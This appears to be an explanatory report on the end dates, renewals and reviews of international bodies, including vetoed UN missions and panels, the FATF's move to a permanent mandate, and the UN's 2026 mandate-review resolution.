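The governments that wanted the investigations to continue moved them to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In its first report, in 2020, the team it set up held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. The investigations had resumed after a gap, but without the Security Council's authority. Russia could dismiss the new findings more easily because it had voted to create the first team but had opposed the second from the beginning.

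### Monitors for North Korea

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen members of the Security Council had voted for renewal and China had abstained. The veto meant that the panel closed on 30 April. By then its work also covered Russia's imports of North Korean weapons.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, so the veto did not keep that subject out of public reports.

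The replacement is still weaker in some respects. The UN panel had included experts from Russia and China, and when they agreed to a finding, other governments had good reason to trust it. The new team represents only governments critical of North Korea. It also has no formal role in the Council, whose sanctions committee still exists but has no experts of its own.

### A majority vote on Yemen

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, decides by a simple majority of those voting. In 2017 it appointed a group of experts to investigate abuses in Yemen, where a coalition led by Saudi Arabia was fighting the Houthi movement on behalf of the Yemeni government. The experts reported that all sides might have committed war crimes.

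On 7 October 2021, the Human Rights Council rejected a proposal to renew the group's mandate for two years, by 21 votes to 18 with seven abstentions. It was the first draft resolution the Council had voted down since it began work in 2006. Saudi Arabia was not a member at the time but had lobbied against renewal. The proposal would have passed if two of the governments that voted against it had voted in favour.

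Majority voting therefore makes it harder for governments to close an investigation into their own conduct, but does not prevent it. Syria needed one ally with a veto in the Security Council, while Saudi Arabia and its partners needed 21 votes.

No international body with the same task replaced the Yemen experts. The Security Council kept its Yemen sanctions panel, which could document some of the same abuses, but the panel's main job was to report on violations of the sanctions. The UN also continued to assist a national commission that the Yemeni government had set up, but the commission depended on that government, which was a party to the war.

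### Macedonia and Taiwan

The UN peacekeeping force in Macedonia lost its mandate for a reason almost unrelated to its work. The UN had sent troops there in December 1992 to watch the borders with Serbia and Albania, so that the wars in Yugoslavia would not spread. It was the first UN force deployed to prevent a war. By early 1999 it had about 1,000 soldiers, fighting had broken out in neighbouring Kosovo, and the secretary-general recommended extending the mandate by another six months.

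In January 1999 Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China regards as part of its own territory. On 25 February China vetoed the renewal of UNPREDEP, the UN peacekeeping mission in Macedonia. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and Russia abstained. The mandate expired three days later. China said that Macedonia was stable and that the UN should spend its limited money elsewhere, but most observers attributed the veto to Macedonia's relations with Taiwan.

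NATO began bombing Yugoslavia less than a month after the UN force lost its mandate, and hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed from Kosovo into Macedonia. In 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels fought the Macedonian government for several months, until a peace agreement and a small NATO force that collected the rebels' weapons helped to end the conflict. The UN force might not have prevented the rebellion, which also had causes inside the country, because it was small and its job was to watch the borders. NATO already had troops in Macedonia before the UN left, though they were not neutral observers.

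### Lebanon's scheduled end

The Security Council can also decide in advance to close a mission, as it did with UNIFIL, the force it sent to southern Lebanon in 1978. Israel and the United States had long complained that UNIFIL did not stop Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, from building up its forces near the Israeli border. France and several other Council members wanted the force to stay until the Lebanese army could take over. In August 2025 the Council agreed on a last extension, and the United States made clear it would not support another.

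The unanimous vote therefore took place under the threat of a future veto, and it does not show that every member thought UNIFIL had failed. Still, the result was much more orderly than a lapse. UNIFIL had sixteen months' notice, and the Council asked the secretary-general to propose, by 1 June 2026, other ways for the UN to help monitor the border. MINURSO, by contrast, had one day between the failed votes and the end of its mandate.

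The weakness of a planned end is that members have to choose the date before they know what conditions will be like. The Council had not moved UNIFIL's date by late November 2026, despite the new war in Lebanon. It had been more flexible with the Macedonian force, which it extended in December 1997 for "a final period" until August 1998. It dropped that deadline in July as the fighting in Kosovo grew worse.

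### Why these bodies ended

| Body | Vote on renewal | Main reason it ended | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force in Macedonia, 1999 | 13 to 1, vetoed by China | A quarrel over Taiwan | Nothing similar |
| Chemical weapons investigators in Syria, 2017 | 12 to 2 in the last of four votes, vetoed by Russia | Findings against Russia's ally | A team at the OPCW |
| Experts on Yemen, 2021 | 18 to 21 | Opposition from governments under investigation | Nothing equivalent |
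| Experts on North Korea, 2024 | 13 to 1, vetoed by Russia | Scrutiny of North Korea and Russia | A team of eleven governments |
| MINURSO, 2026 | 11 to 1, vetoed by Russia; then 3 to 1, too few votes | A quarrel over who should govern the territory | Nothing by December 2026 |
| UNIFIL, due to stop in December 2026 | Unanimous for a final extension | American and Israeli view that it had failed | Undecided |

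None of the five lapses followed a general agreement that the body had failed. Much of the opposition to the investigators in Syria, Yemen and North Korea arose because they were doing their jobs. The Macedonian force lapsed because of an unrelated dispute.

MINURSO is harder to classify. It had failed to organise the referendum for which the Council created it, and Morocco cited its record as a reason to welcome the lapse. But fourteen members had just voted to keep a UN mission in some form. They could not agree whether Morocco's plan should be the only basis for negotiations, so MINURSO belongs mostly with the mission in Macedonia, which also ended because of a dispute its staff could not resolve.

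These are well-known cases, not a representative sample of failed renewals. The list leaves out, for example, the UN observer mission in Georgia, whose renewal Russia vetoed in 2009. It also doesn't show how often members threaten a lapse and then back down. The reasons in the table are interpretations, since China and Russia gave other explanations for some of their vetoes.

Members who agree that a body has failed have the votes to close it in an orderly way, as the Council has done with many missions. This is another, simpler reason why few lapses follow such agreement. Renewals that collapse on the last day are mostly those on which members disagree. These cases are therefore good evidence that end dates sometimes remove institutions that most members want to keep, but they do little to show that end dates never remove bad ones.

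Investigators proved easier to replace than peacekeepers. Governments can pay experts to study satellite images, shipping records and chemical samples without the consent of the country under investigation, but observers on a front line need permission from whoever controls the ground. Even if the General Assembly voted to send new observers to Western Sahara, they could work west of the berm only if Morocco let them in, and Morocco wants the UN to stop dealing with the conflict.

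## Why do temporary bodies become permanent?

The UN mission in Western Sahara lost its mandate on 31 October 2026 because the Security Council could not agree on a renewal. Some other temporary bodies have been renewed so regularly that their members eventually removed the end date. The governments that set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 expected it to finish its work in 1990. Its members kept extending it, and in April 2019 they gave it an open-ended mandate.

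### What the Financial Action Task Force does

Criminals launder money by disguising where it came from, for example by moving drug profits through companies and bank accounts in several countries. The FATF's members have agreed on forty recommendations for preventing this, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction.

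Experts from other countries check whether each country follows the recommendations, in a process called mutual evaluation. They rate its laws against all forty and, since 2013, have also judged how well the laws work in practice. The FATF then publishes two lists. The "grey list" contains countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them. The "black list" has the countries the FATF considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran, and it asks governments to protect their financial systems against them.

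None of this is legally binding. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) states that the mandate is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The lists work mainly through banks. A bank with customers in a listed country may have to make extra checks and answer questions from its regulator, so it may charge those customers more or refuse their business. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. A country can be grey-listed whether or not it is a member of FATF.

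By 2019 the FATF had 36 member countries and territories and two member organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. But 205 countries and territories had committed themselves to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies modelled on it. In a speech published by the FATF (2019), its then president, Marshall Billingslea, told ministers that the FATF had publicly identified 69 jurisdictions with serious weaknesses and that 55 of them had made the necessary reforms. This suggests that public listing is powerful, although the FATF itself decided which reforms were good enough, and passing a law against money laundering is easier than enforcing it.

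### Thirty years of fixed terms

The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, created the FATF at a summit in Paris in July 1989. It had 16 members and a narrow task: to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments were already doing, and propose further measures. It published its forty recommendations the following year and could have stopped there. But recommendations achieve little if countries ignore them, so in 1991 the FATF began to monitor whether its members were following them.

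The members then extended the mandate several times, usually by about five years. BFSB's *FATF Under Review* quotes the secretariat's announcement, shortly before the 2004 decision, that the FATF would "only continue to exist if its member governments agree that it is necessary". The BFSB had an interest in the decision because it promotes the financial industry of the Bahamas, which the FATF had blacklisted in 2000.

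On 14 May 2004 the members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) renewed its mandate until December 2012. The FATF (2004) called the "record 8-year mandate" a sign of their confidence in it. They also wanted stability after expanding its work in 2001 to combat terrorist financing, according to BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate*. Ministers approved another eight-year term in 2012.

| Members' decision | New end date | What else they decided |
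|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1990 | To study money laundering and propose measures |
| 1998 | 2004 | To adopt a five-year plan and seek new members |
| 2004 | December 2012 | To allow for a mid-term review |
| 2012 | 2020 | To support a new standard on financing weapons of mass destruction |
| 2019 | None | That ministers would meet every two years |

The FATF's official reason for removing its end date was that money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons are "enduring concerns" that need a lasting political commitment (FATF 2019). This is a good reason to have some permanent body, but it does not show whether the FATF is doing the job well. Members could have renewed the FATF for its success if money laundering had declined, or because there was more to do if it had grown.

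Closing the FATF had also become much more disruptive. In 1990 it had 16 members and one set of recommendations. By 2019 governments around the world had written those recommendations into their laws, and the IMF and the World Bank used them in their own assessments of countries. The Security Council had recognised the FATF's role in a resolution only weeks earlier. If the mandate had lapsed, national laws would have stayed in force, but nobody would have been in charge of updating the shared standard. Each renewal gave other institutions more time to build on the FATF's work, which made the next renewal harder to refuse.

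An end date in a non-binding mandate is also weaker than one in a Security Council resolution. Peacekeepers lose their authority to operate when their mandate lapses, but finance officials don't need a mandate to meet in Paris and discuss money laundering. If their mandate had lapsed, they could have carried on informally or set up a similar group.

### What replaced the end date

Under the 2019 mandate, ministers meet every two years, starting in 2022, to set priorities and "review, as necessary, this Mandate". This review clause is weak because ministers decide whether a review is necessary. They also extended the president's term from one year to two and agreed on a new way to fund the organisation.

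Even so, ministers have met more often since they removed the end date. Billingslea told them in 2019 that they had last met in 2012 and that renewing the FATF's priorities was "long overdue". He proposed meeting every four years, and they chose every two years. Under an eight-year term, ministers could leave the FATF to their officials until the mandate was close to expiring. A regular meeting can therefore get more attention from senior politicians than a distant end date.

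At their first meeting under the new mandate, ministers called the FATF a "permanent body" and chose priorities for the next two years, including better recovery of criminals' assets. They also admitted that their own countries had significant gaps in following the FATF's recommendations and promised to close them during the next round of evaluations (FATF, *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2022).

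Lewis (2022), in *Everything you need to know about the outcomes from a busy week*, was unimpressed by this promise. David Lewis had been the FATF's executive secretary, its most senior permanent official. He pointed out that members had been obliged to follow the recommendations since 1989 and that the next round might not finish until 2031. By his count, only the Cayman Islands, Macau, Malta and Uruguay complied at least largely with all forty recommendations. Malta was on the grey list at the time. But Lewis welcomed the ministers' new role in choosing priorities. Each president had added priorities, and members complained about the growing list but felt unable to stop it.

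At their 2024 meeting, ministers promised to increase the FATF's core funding, welcomed Indonesia as its fortieth member, and recalled that the FATF had suspended Russia in February 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine. They also promised to refine the criteria for deciding which countries pose the greatest threat (FATF, *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2024).

On 17 April 2026, ministers agreed to concentrate on fraud and on directing resources to the largest risks. FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) announces that they will next meet in 2028. The FATF (2026) reports that delegates had already agreed on the priorities for 2026–2028 in February, for ministers to endorse in April. The Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026) reports that the EU's member states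 had authorised the European Commission to sign the declaration by 9 April.

Officials prepare most international declarations in advance, and here they may have proposed only what they expected their ministers to accept, so ministers may still have had influence. But ministers left the mandate unchanged in their 2022 and 2024 declarations, and the announcement of the 2026 meeting mentions no change to it. The meetings have been useful for deciding what the FATF should do next, but there is little sign that ministers have used them to ask whether it should have its present powers.

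### Did any renewal change the FATF?

The largest change in the FATF's work came within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it took on the financing of terrorism. Its mandate was not due to expire for nearly three years, but the members did not need a renewal deadline to act because they all saw the same emergency.

The FATF's work on weapons of mass destruction is more closely connected to the timetable. The members allowed for a mid-term review in 2004 and revised the mandate in 2008. The revised text already anticipated this work, according to FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers and Representatives of the Financial Action Task Force*, which ministers adopted in 2012. By then the FATF had a new standard, and ministers agreed that the mutual evaluations should cover it. The 2012 renewal therefore confirmed a change that had begun four years earlier.

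Renewals probably had more effect on membership. In 1998, members reviewing the FATF's future named China and India as countries they wanted to admit. Neither had joined by 2004, so in the new mandate the members told the FATF to "continue to actively work" towards admitting them, according to Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions* (2004). China joined in 2007 and India in 2010. The renewals kept their admission on the agenda, though the growing importance of both economies would have been a reason to admit them anyway.

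The 2019 decision changed how the FATF was governed. The FATF had been looking for ways to strengthen its institutional basis since at least 2017–18, with support from the G20 group of large economies, and the approaching end date gave members a reason to review its whole structure. One result of the review was that the FATF's mandate would no longer have an end date.

If ministers had chosen another eight-year term in 2019, it would have expired in 2028. The FATF decides by consensus, so a member that objected to Russia's suspension could have demanded concessions in return for renewal. Because the mandate now has no end date, such a member has less leverage, but members that want to narrow the FATF's powers need everyone's agreement.

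### Could renewals have helped non-members?

The countries with the strongest complaints had no vote on the FATF's renewal. About 170 of the 205 jurisdictions that had accepted its standards by 2019 were not members in their own right. Their governments could say that richer countries had written the rules, judged whether others followed them, and left poorer countries to pay much of the cost. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the FATF answered to the governments that gave it power but not to many of those it affected.

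An end date does not solve this problem, because members decide on renewal and have little reason to close a body whose burdens fall mostly on others. Countries outside the FATF had to rely on sympathetic members or on other organisations. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF blacklisted 23 countries and territories, none of them members at the time. Most of them belonged to the IMF and the World Bank, which were uneasy about the blacklisting. In 2002, two years before the FATF's mandate came up for renewal, the IMF and the World Bank agreed to use its standards in their own assessments for a trial period, and the FATF agreed not to start another round of blacklisting during it.

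Countries outside the FATF have gained influence in other ways since then. Some of the largest became members. The regional bodies can attend the FATF's closed meetings, though only members take part in its decisions. In 2024 ministers acknowledged that many of the countries with serious weaknesses had little capacity to fix them. That October the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on countries with larger financial systems and give the least developed countries more time before listing them. This was probably its most direct response to poorer countries' complaints, and it came four years after the last fixed term ended.

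Admitting the most powerful outsiders, China and India, to the FATF may have made things harder for the rest. Small countries could once have hoped that the two would support their complaints from outside. Both now have a say in how the FATF works and less reason to challenge its authority.

A different renewal rule could have given non-members some power, for example by requiring a majority of the regional bodies to approve each new term. The existing members would have had to accept this rule first, and it would have let countries with poor controls on money laundering weaken the body that evaluates them.

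### The UN refugee agency

The UN General Assembly created the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees for three years, starting in January 1951. Its main purpose was to help people in Europe displaced by the Second World War and its aftermath. The United States wanted a small, temporary office and gave it little support at first.

New refugees soon made the original plan unrealistic. About 200,000 people fled Hungary after Soviet troops crushed an uprising there in 1956, and the agency coordinated much of the help they received. In the following decades it took on refugees from wars in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Assembly renewed the agency's mandate for five years at a time, the last time in December 2002. A year later it removed the time limit and decided that the agency should continue "until the refugee problem is solved".

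The agency's mandate still formally ends when there are no more refugees, but nobody expects that to happen, and the Assembly did not say who would decide that it had. The agency must also give the Assembly a strategic review every ten years, but its existence does not depend on the review.

As with the FATF, the problem the refugee agency was set up to address lasted longer than the founders expected. But unlike with the FATF, every UN member could vote on the agency's renewals, including poor countries that received large numbers of refugees, though the refugees themselves could not.

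UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, has kept its end date. The General Assembly created it in 1949 and still usually renews its mandate for three years at a time. Many Palestinians and Arab governments object to anything that suggests the refugees' situation is permanent, so the end date is partly a way of saying that the conflict still needs a political solution. UNRWA is nevertheless now older than most UN bodies that never had an end date.

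### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss how to run the internet. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, governments could not settle a dispute about whether the United States had too much control over the internet address system, so they agreed to create a forum that could discuss the subject but not make binding decisions.

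Governments asked the UN secretary-general to examine within five years whether the Internet Governance Forum should continue. The General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten years in 2015, and made it permanent in December 2025. At both renewals, governments asked for improvements, such as more participation by people from developing countries. The renewals gave critics a regular opportunity to ask for changes, although the forum's basic character stayed the same.

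The forum probably survived in part because it had so little power. It could not impose rules on any government, so even governments it disappointed had little reason to fight to close it. It was also cheap to continue because its secretariat is small and relies on voluntary contributions. Supporters of a permanent mandate hoped it would bring more reliable funding, but governments can still decline to pay for a permanent body.

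### The Climate Investment Funds

In 2008 a group of governments created the Climate Investment Funds, which the World Bank hosts, to pay for clean energy and other climate projects in developing countries. Governments were then negotiating a new system of climate finance at the UN. Many developing countries worried that a fund at the World Bank, where rich countries have more votes, would pre-empt the result. The founding documents therefore included a sunset clause, under which the funds would take steps to close once the new UN system was "effective".

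The UN talks led to the Green Climate Fund, which approved its first projects in 2015, but the Climate Investment Funds stayed open. Their supporters argued that developing countries needed far more money than the new fund could supply and that closing the older funds would waste their experience. In 2019 the governments on the older funds' committees postponed the closure without setting a new date.

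The sunset clause depended on governments judging when the new system was effective, and those governments had reasons to delay. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committees. Rich countries could continue to use an organisation they had helped to design, and developing countries could continue to receive its money. Critics who had relied on the clause to protect the UN's role had no way to enforce it.

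The funds have since become harder to close. In January 2025 they began selling bonds, starting with a $500 million issue. Investors expect repayment over several years, so the funds must continue in some form until they have paid their debts, even if the governments change their minds.

### How common is this?

Members removed or postponed the end date of each of these four bodies, so looking only at them makes end dates seem ineffective. Suppose a group of temporary bodies each face ten renewal votes, with a 10% risk of closure each time. Only about 35% of them would survive all ten. A researcher who studied only the survivors would see only renewals and might conclude that the votes had been a formality, although nearly two-thirds of the bodies had closed.

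A fairer test would use a broad sample of organisations, including those that ended. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. They drew most of the sample at random from a list of 534, ensuring a mix of regions and subjects, and added some prominent organisations such as the UN and NATO.

They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three member states, had not held a full meeting for more than ten years, or had lost its secretariat. Organisations whose work had been taken over by another were counted separately, as replaced or merged. By 2014, 36 of the 150 organisations had died, 16 had been replaced, nine had merged into other organisations and 89 were still alive. Organisations were most vulnerable in their first few decades.

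Debre and Dijkstra then estimated how various features affected an organisation's risk of dying in a given year. For those with more than 50 staff, the estimated risk was 77% to 90% lower, depending on the period and the other factors included. Only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation Comecon, and a bureau for computing policy. Wars between members, economic decline and the spread of power among members had no clear effect.

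A large staff can help an organisation survive by finding compromises between governments, moving into new work when the old work runs out, or looking for other supporters. When the United States stopped funding UNRWA in 2018, for example, the agency campaigned for larger contributions from other governments. This is a problem for the control explanation of end dates, in which the members judge the staff and decide whether the organisation continues, because a large staff may be able to influence that decision.

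But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and would probably keep those organisations anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and do not claim to have settled which is the cause. Their staff data also have a weakness that could exaggerate the effect. They found exact numbers for only 100 of the organisations, and most of the gaps were for organisations that had ended. When the available descriptions gave no sign of a large staff, they classified the organisation as small. Some of the organisations that ended may therefore look small only because they left few records.

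### What the figures say about sunset clauses

Debre and Dijkstra expected flexible organisations to survive longer because their members could adapt them to new circumstances, but they found no clear evidence of this. Their data cannot support the conclusion that sunset clauses make no difference to survival.

They recorded only whether a founding treaty contained either a sunset clause or an amendment procedure. An organisation that will close in five years unless its members renew it therefore gets the same score as a permanent one whose members can amend its treaty, although the first ends by default and the second continues. Amendment procedures are also common, so they may account for most of the positive scores.

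The estimate for this combined feature is also very imprecise. In one version of the analysis, the estimated risk of death is 25% lower, but the usual margin of error runs from about 75% lower to more than twice as high. The result is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

Debre and Dijkstra also coded each treaty as it stood when the organisation began, so their measure would not show whether members later added or removed an end date. They studied whole organisations with their own member states, which excludes peacekeeping missions and other bodies within the UN. Most of the renewals discussed so far concern such bodies.

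Even with better data on end dates, researchers would face the problem that states do not choose them at random. Koremenos found that states use limited terms more often when they are uncertain how an agreement will turn out. Organisations with sunset clauses might therefore close more often because they began as riskier projects, even if the clauses helped them. States might also put end dates on projects they expected to need only briefly. Counting every such closure as a failure would misclassify organisations that had finished their work.

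*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), by the political scientist Julia Gray, found that about 38% of international economic organisations were "zombies", which continued to exist but made little progress towards their goals. Only about half were active in pursuing their goals, and about 10% were dead. Organisations that could attract capable staff and had more freedom to act were more likely to remain active.

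An end date may be most useful for zombie organisations. A government that gets little from a small organisation may not think closing it is worth the diplomatic effort, especially if another member is fond of it or hosts its headquarters. If the mandate lapses by default, the organisation's supporters have to make the effort to renew it. This might remove organisations that nobody wants enough to defend, but it would have much less effect on one like the FATF, whose members wanted to keep it each time its mandate came up for renewal.

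## Do scheduled reviews change anything?

A required review is milder than an end date, because no government can threaten to close the body by withholding its vote. But members can also ignore the findings or skip the review without consequence. This has long been a problem at the United Nations, whose members have been trying to clear out old mandates since 1954.

### The same texts, year after year

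The UN's main bodies and their subsidiaries have adopted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946. For its 2025 review, the UN concentrated on the nearly 4,000 that its budgets still cite, most of which have no review clause. About 50 of the citations refer to mandates that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, a set of targets for 2015.

A mandate without a review clause may still get regular attention. The General Assembly's agenda for 2023–24 included 371 items that it discusses regularly, 215 of them every year. In 2024, it was still adopting resolutions on more than 30% of the subjects its 1990 resolutions covered. But since 2010, more than half of its resolutions on recurring subjects have been very or extremely similar to earlier versions.

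Some of this repetition is useful. The United Nations points out that a small change of wording can make a large practical difference, and that repeated discussion can build agreement. The repetition is also expensive. The secretariat spent more than $360 million on the direct costs of meetings and reports in 2024, over a tenth of the UN's regular budget. Nearly 65% of that year's reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads each.

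The Assembly already has a yearly opportunity to reconsider many of its mandates, but it usually adopts much the same text again. One reason, South Africa's delegate said in June 2026, is that diplomats become attached to resolutions they have worked on for a long time (transcript of the UN's *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review*). Discussing the resolutions more often would not remove that attachment.

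Over a decade, the members discontinued more than 50 of the committees and forums that the secretariat supports, but created more than 60 new ones.

### Two earlier attempts

In 1997 Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed that the General Assembly put a time limit on every new initiative that needed a new organisation or a large amount of money. Each would end unless the Assembly renewed it. The Assembly asked for more details and kept postponing a decision. Annan raised the idea again in 2000, but the Assembly never adopted it as a general rule.

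Many developing countries worried that rich countries would use the time limits to cut development programmes. Since the 1980s the Assembly has usually settled its budget by consensus, even though developing countries have a large majority and could outvote the rich ones. A programme that needed renewal would therefore probably have had to survive bargaining with the countries that paid for most of it.

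The next attempt was a review without end dates. At a summit in 2005, world leaders called for a review of all mandates more than five years old. The secretariat counted about 9,000 mandates in total and published a list in 2006. Members then disagreed about which ones the leaders had meant. The United States and other rich countries wanted to include old mandates that the Assembly had since renewed. Developing countries wanted to leave those out, which reduced the number to about 400.

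Members also disagreed about how to use any savings. Developing countries wanted the money to go to development, while some of the largest contributors hoped to pay less. By the time the process ended in 2008, members had agreed to set aside fewer than a hundred mandates, most of them because the work was already complete.

The United Nations now considers the 2006 method, which took up mandates one at a time, "ultimately unmanageable". Governments also had little incentive to end mandates. Each mandate had supporters who would notice its loss, while removing it would only slightly shorten everyone's agenda. A government that gave up a mandate it favoured could not be sure that others would do the same, and if governments failed to agree, they all kept their mandates.

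### What the Assembly adopted in 2026

The current rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), usually known as Resolution 80/251. The Assembly adopted it on 31 March 2026 by 168 votes to 4, with no abstentions. Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026).

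Members agreed to put a review clause in every mandate they create or renew. They encouraged reviews every three to five years, which should examine what a mandate has achieved, not just how many meetings and reports it has produced. A government that proposes a new mandate must circulate a short note explaining its purpose, its likely cost and how it relates to existing mandates.

Members were much more cautious about ending mandates. The secretary-general had suggested putting expiry clauses in new resolutions, as the Assembly itself had recommended a few years earlier. In Resolution 80/251, members promised to include "retirement clauses" only "as appropriate". They also reaffirmed that a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out, it reaches any end date set for it, or members decide to change or end it. The default rule is therefore unchanged. If members skip a review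 due in 2030, or hold it and cannot agree, the mandate continues.

The Assembly will separately review its existing mandates. Unless members agree otherwise, it will exempt several kinds, including mandates in the UN Charter and those that set universal norms, address current political situations affecting international peace, or created institutions. Because mandates that created institutions are exempt, members may use the review to remove reports and meetings but are unlikely to use it to ask whether a UN body should still exist.

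According to IPS's *UN80*, Brian Wallace, the Jamaican ambassador who helped lead the negotiations, thought the vote showed that members were willing to hold the UN to account for its decisions. The resolution will give members clearer standards and more evidence for judging a mandate, and so more of what Grant and Keohane consider necessary for accountability. But it adds no sanction for a mandate that fails its review.

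### The working group's first months

A working group open to all member states has until 30 April 2027 to turn the resolution into practical rules. By the end of May 2026 it had produced templates for new resolutions, with model clauses for review and retirement. On 2 June one of its chairs announced that the first explanatory note for a new mandate had arrived that day.

The group then had to agree by the end of August on criteria for renewing, changing, merging or retiring the Assembly's mandates, and on a procedure for reviewing existing ones. It was still working on both at its 16 July meeting, according to the UN's transcript.

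The secretariat moved faster on matters it could handle itself. Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, told the group on 26 June that several reports on largely finished construction projects could be combined into one, and that links to online databases could replace some reports that mostly contained data. He also promised better information about which mandates each part of the budget pays for, according to the UN's transcript. These changes are sensible and few governments would oppose them, but they leave the mandates in place.

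The committees of the General Assembly began their autumn negotiations in October. Thibault Camelli's *Walk the Talk* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) called these negotiations the first real test of the resolution, because governments find it harder to keep such promises when every delegation wants its own paragraph in a text. Camelli suggested that the chairs of all six main committees announce that the new rules apply to every draft, so that no government could treat them as optional.

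The number of mandates is still a problem. If members reviewed all of the nearly 4,000 active documents every five years, they would need to do about 800 reviews a year, or more than three every working day. This is why many governments want to review related mandates together. The secretary-general must give members a list of inactive, duplicative and completed mandates by the end of December 2026, which could be a manageable place to start.

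### What governments want from a review

South Korea has called for all new mandates to include an expiry or review clause. The European Union has proposed four tests for existing mandates: whether the subject still needs international attention, whether the mandate produces results, whether anyone else is already doing the work, and whether the results justify the cost. The United States liked these tests but expected disagreement about how to apply them. It suggested starting with overlap between mandates, which it thought a little easier to judge.

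Pakistan's delegate doubted that overlap was easy to judge, noting that governments often disagree about whether two mandates duplicate each other or usefully approach a subject from different directions. Pakistan also said that members had not agreed to treat a mandate's age as a reason to retire it. The United Kingdom, by contrast, was open to examining mandates that had been inactive for more than 20 years.

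The G77, a group of developing countries that negotiates together with China, wants member states to lead every review, and it wants each UN body to examine the mandates that body created. It accepts that the secretariat should supply data and analysis, as long as these are neutral and do not prejudge the decision. It also wants savings to go to development where possible, which developing countries also wanted in 2006.

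The poorest countries also object that a mandate may have poor results because nobody paid for it. Nepal argued on their behalf that members should respond to a lack of money by providing more, not by retiring the mandate. This is a serious problem for any review based on results. In more than 15% of its 2024 resolutions, the Assembly told the UN to do new work "within existing resources", so governments can create a mandate without funding it and later cite its weak results as a reason to close it.

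Human rights groups are wary of standard rules. *UN80 member states agree on modalities for review of UN mandates*, from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which supports human rights campaigners at the UN, describes a submission on the subject. The submission urges governments to avoid uniform approaches and collective reviews, and to consider how long each human rights mandate needs to last. A standard end date would be the clearest example of a uniform approach, and would give governments under investigation a regular opportunity to remove their investigators, as happened to the experts on Yemen in 2021.

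Some campaigners support reform. In *It is time for States and other actors*, Marc Limon, who runs the human rights think tank Universal Rights Group, urges the Human Rights Council to "get serious" about it. The Council already has to renew most of its expert mandates, usually every three years for those on a subject such as torture and every year for those on a particular country. Wider use of end dates would therefore matter more for mandates that the General Assembly has left open-ended.

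### Reviews in founding treaties

Some founders have tried to make reviews harder to avoid by writing them into the treaty that creates an organisation. The best-known example is the UN Charter, negotiated in 1945. Many smaller countries disliked the veto, and Article 109 gave them some hope of changing it later. If members had not held a conference to review the Charter before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to hold one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and seven of the Security Council's eleven members could then call the conference, and no permanent member could veto the decision.

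The clause worked partly as its drafters intended. In 1955 the Assembly voted to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee of all members to choose the date. The Security Council agreed, with the Soviet Union voting against. The committee repeatedly postponed the choice, then stopped meeting in the late 1960s, and the conference has never taken place.

One reason is that a conference could only have proposed changes, which two-thirds of the members would still have had to ratify. Any permanent member of the Security Council could also have blocked a limit on the veto by refusing to ratify it, so the veto's critics had little to gain. When members enlarged the Security Council from eleven to fifteen in the 1960s, they used the Charter's ordinary amendment procedure and did not need a review conference.

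The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took effect in 1957, has a similar clause. It required members to consider at their fifth annual conference whether to hold a general review, which a majority could approve. Members have amended a few provisions since then, mostly on the membership of the agency's governing board, but have never rewritten the statute as a whole. Even small amendments can stall. In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the board from 35 to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

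The agency's powers grew considerably anyway, for reasons that had little to do with the review clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required most of its members to accept the agency's inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them. In response, the agency's board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more information and more places.

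The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Article 154 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires its members to carry out a "general and systematic review" every five years of how the system is working. The convention took effect in 1994, but in 2000 members considered it too early for a serious review, and they did not commission a full one until 2015.

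Outside consultants did much of the work on the review of the International Seabed Authority, and members received the final report in 2017. The Authority then adopted its first strategic plan, and its governing council began to meet more often. The commission that examines mining applications had done much of its work in private, and the review led to calls for it to hold more open meetings. These were useful improvements, but members kept the Authority's basic structure. Environmental groups continued to object that the same organisation both promotes mining and protects the seabed from it.

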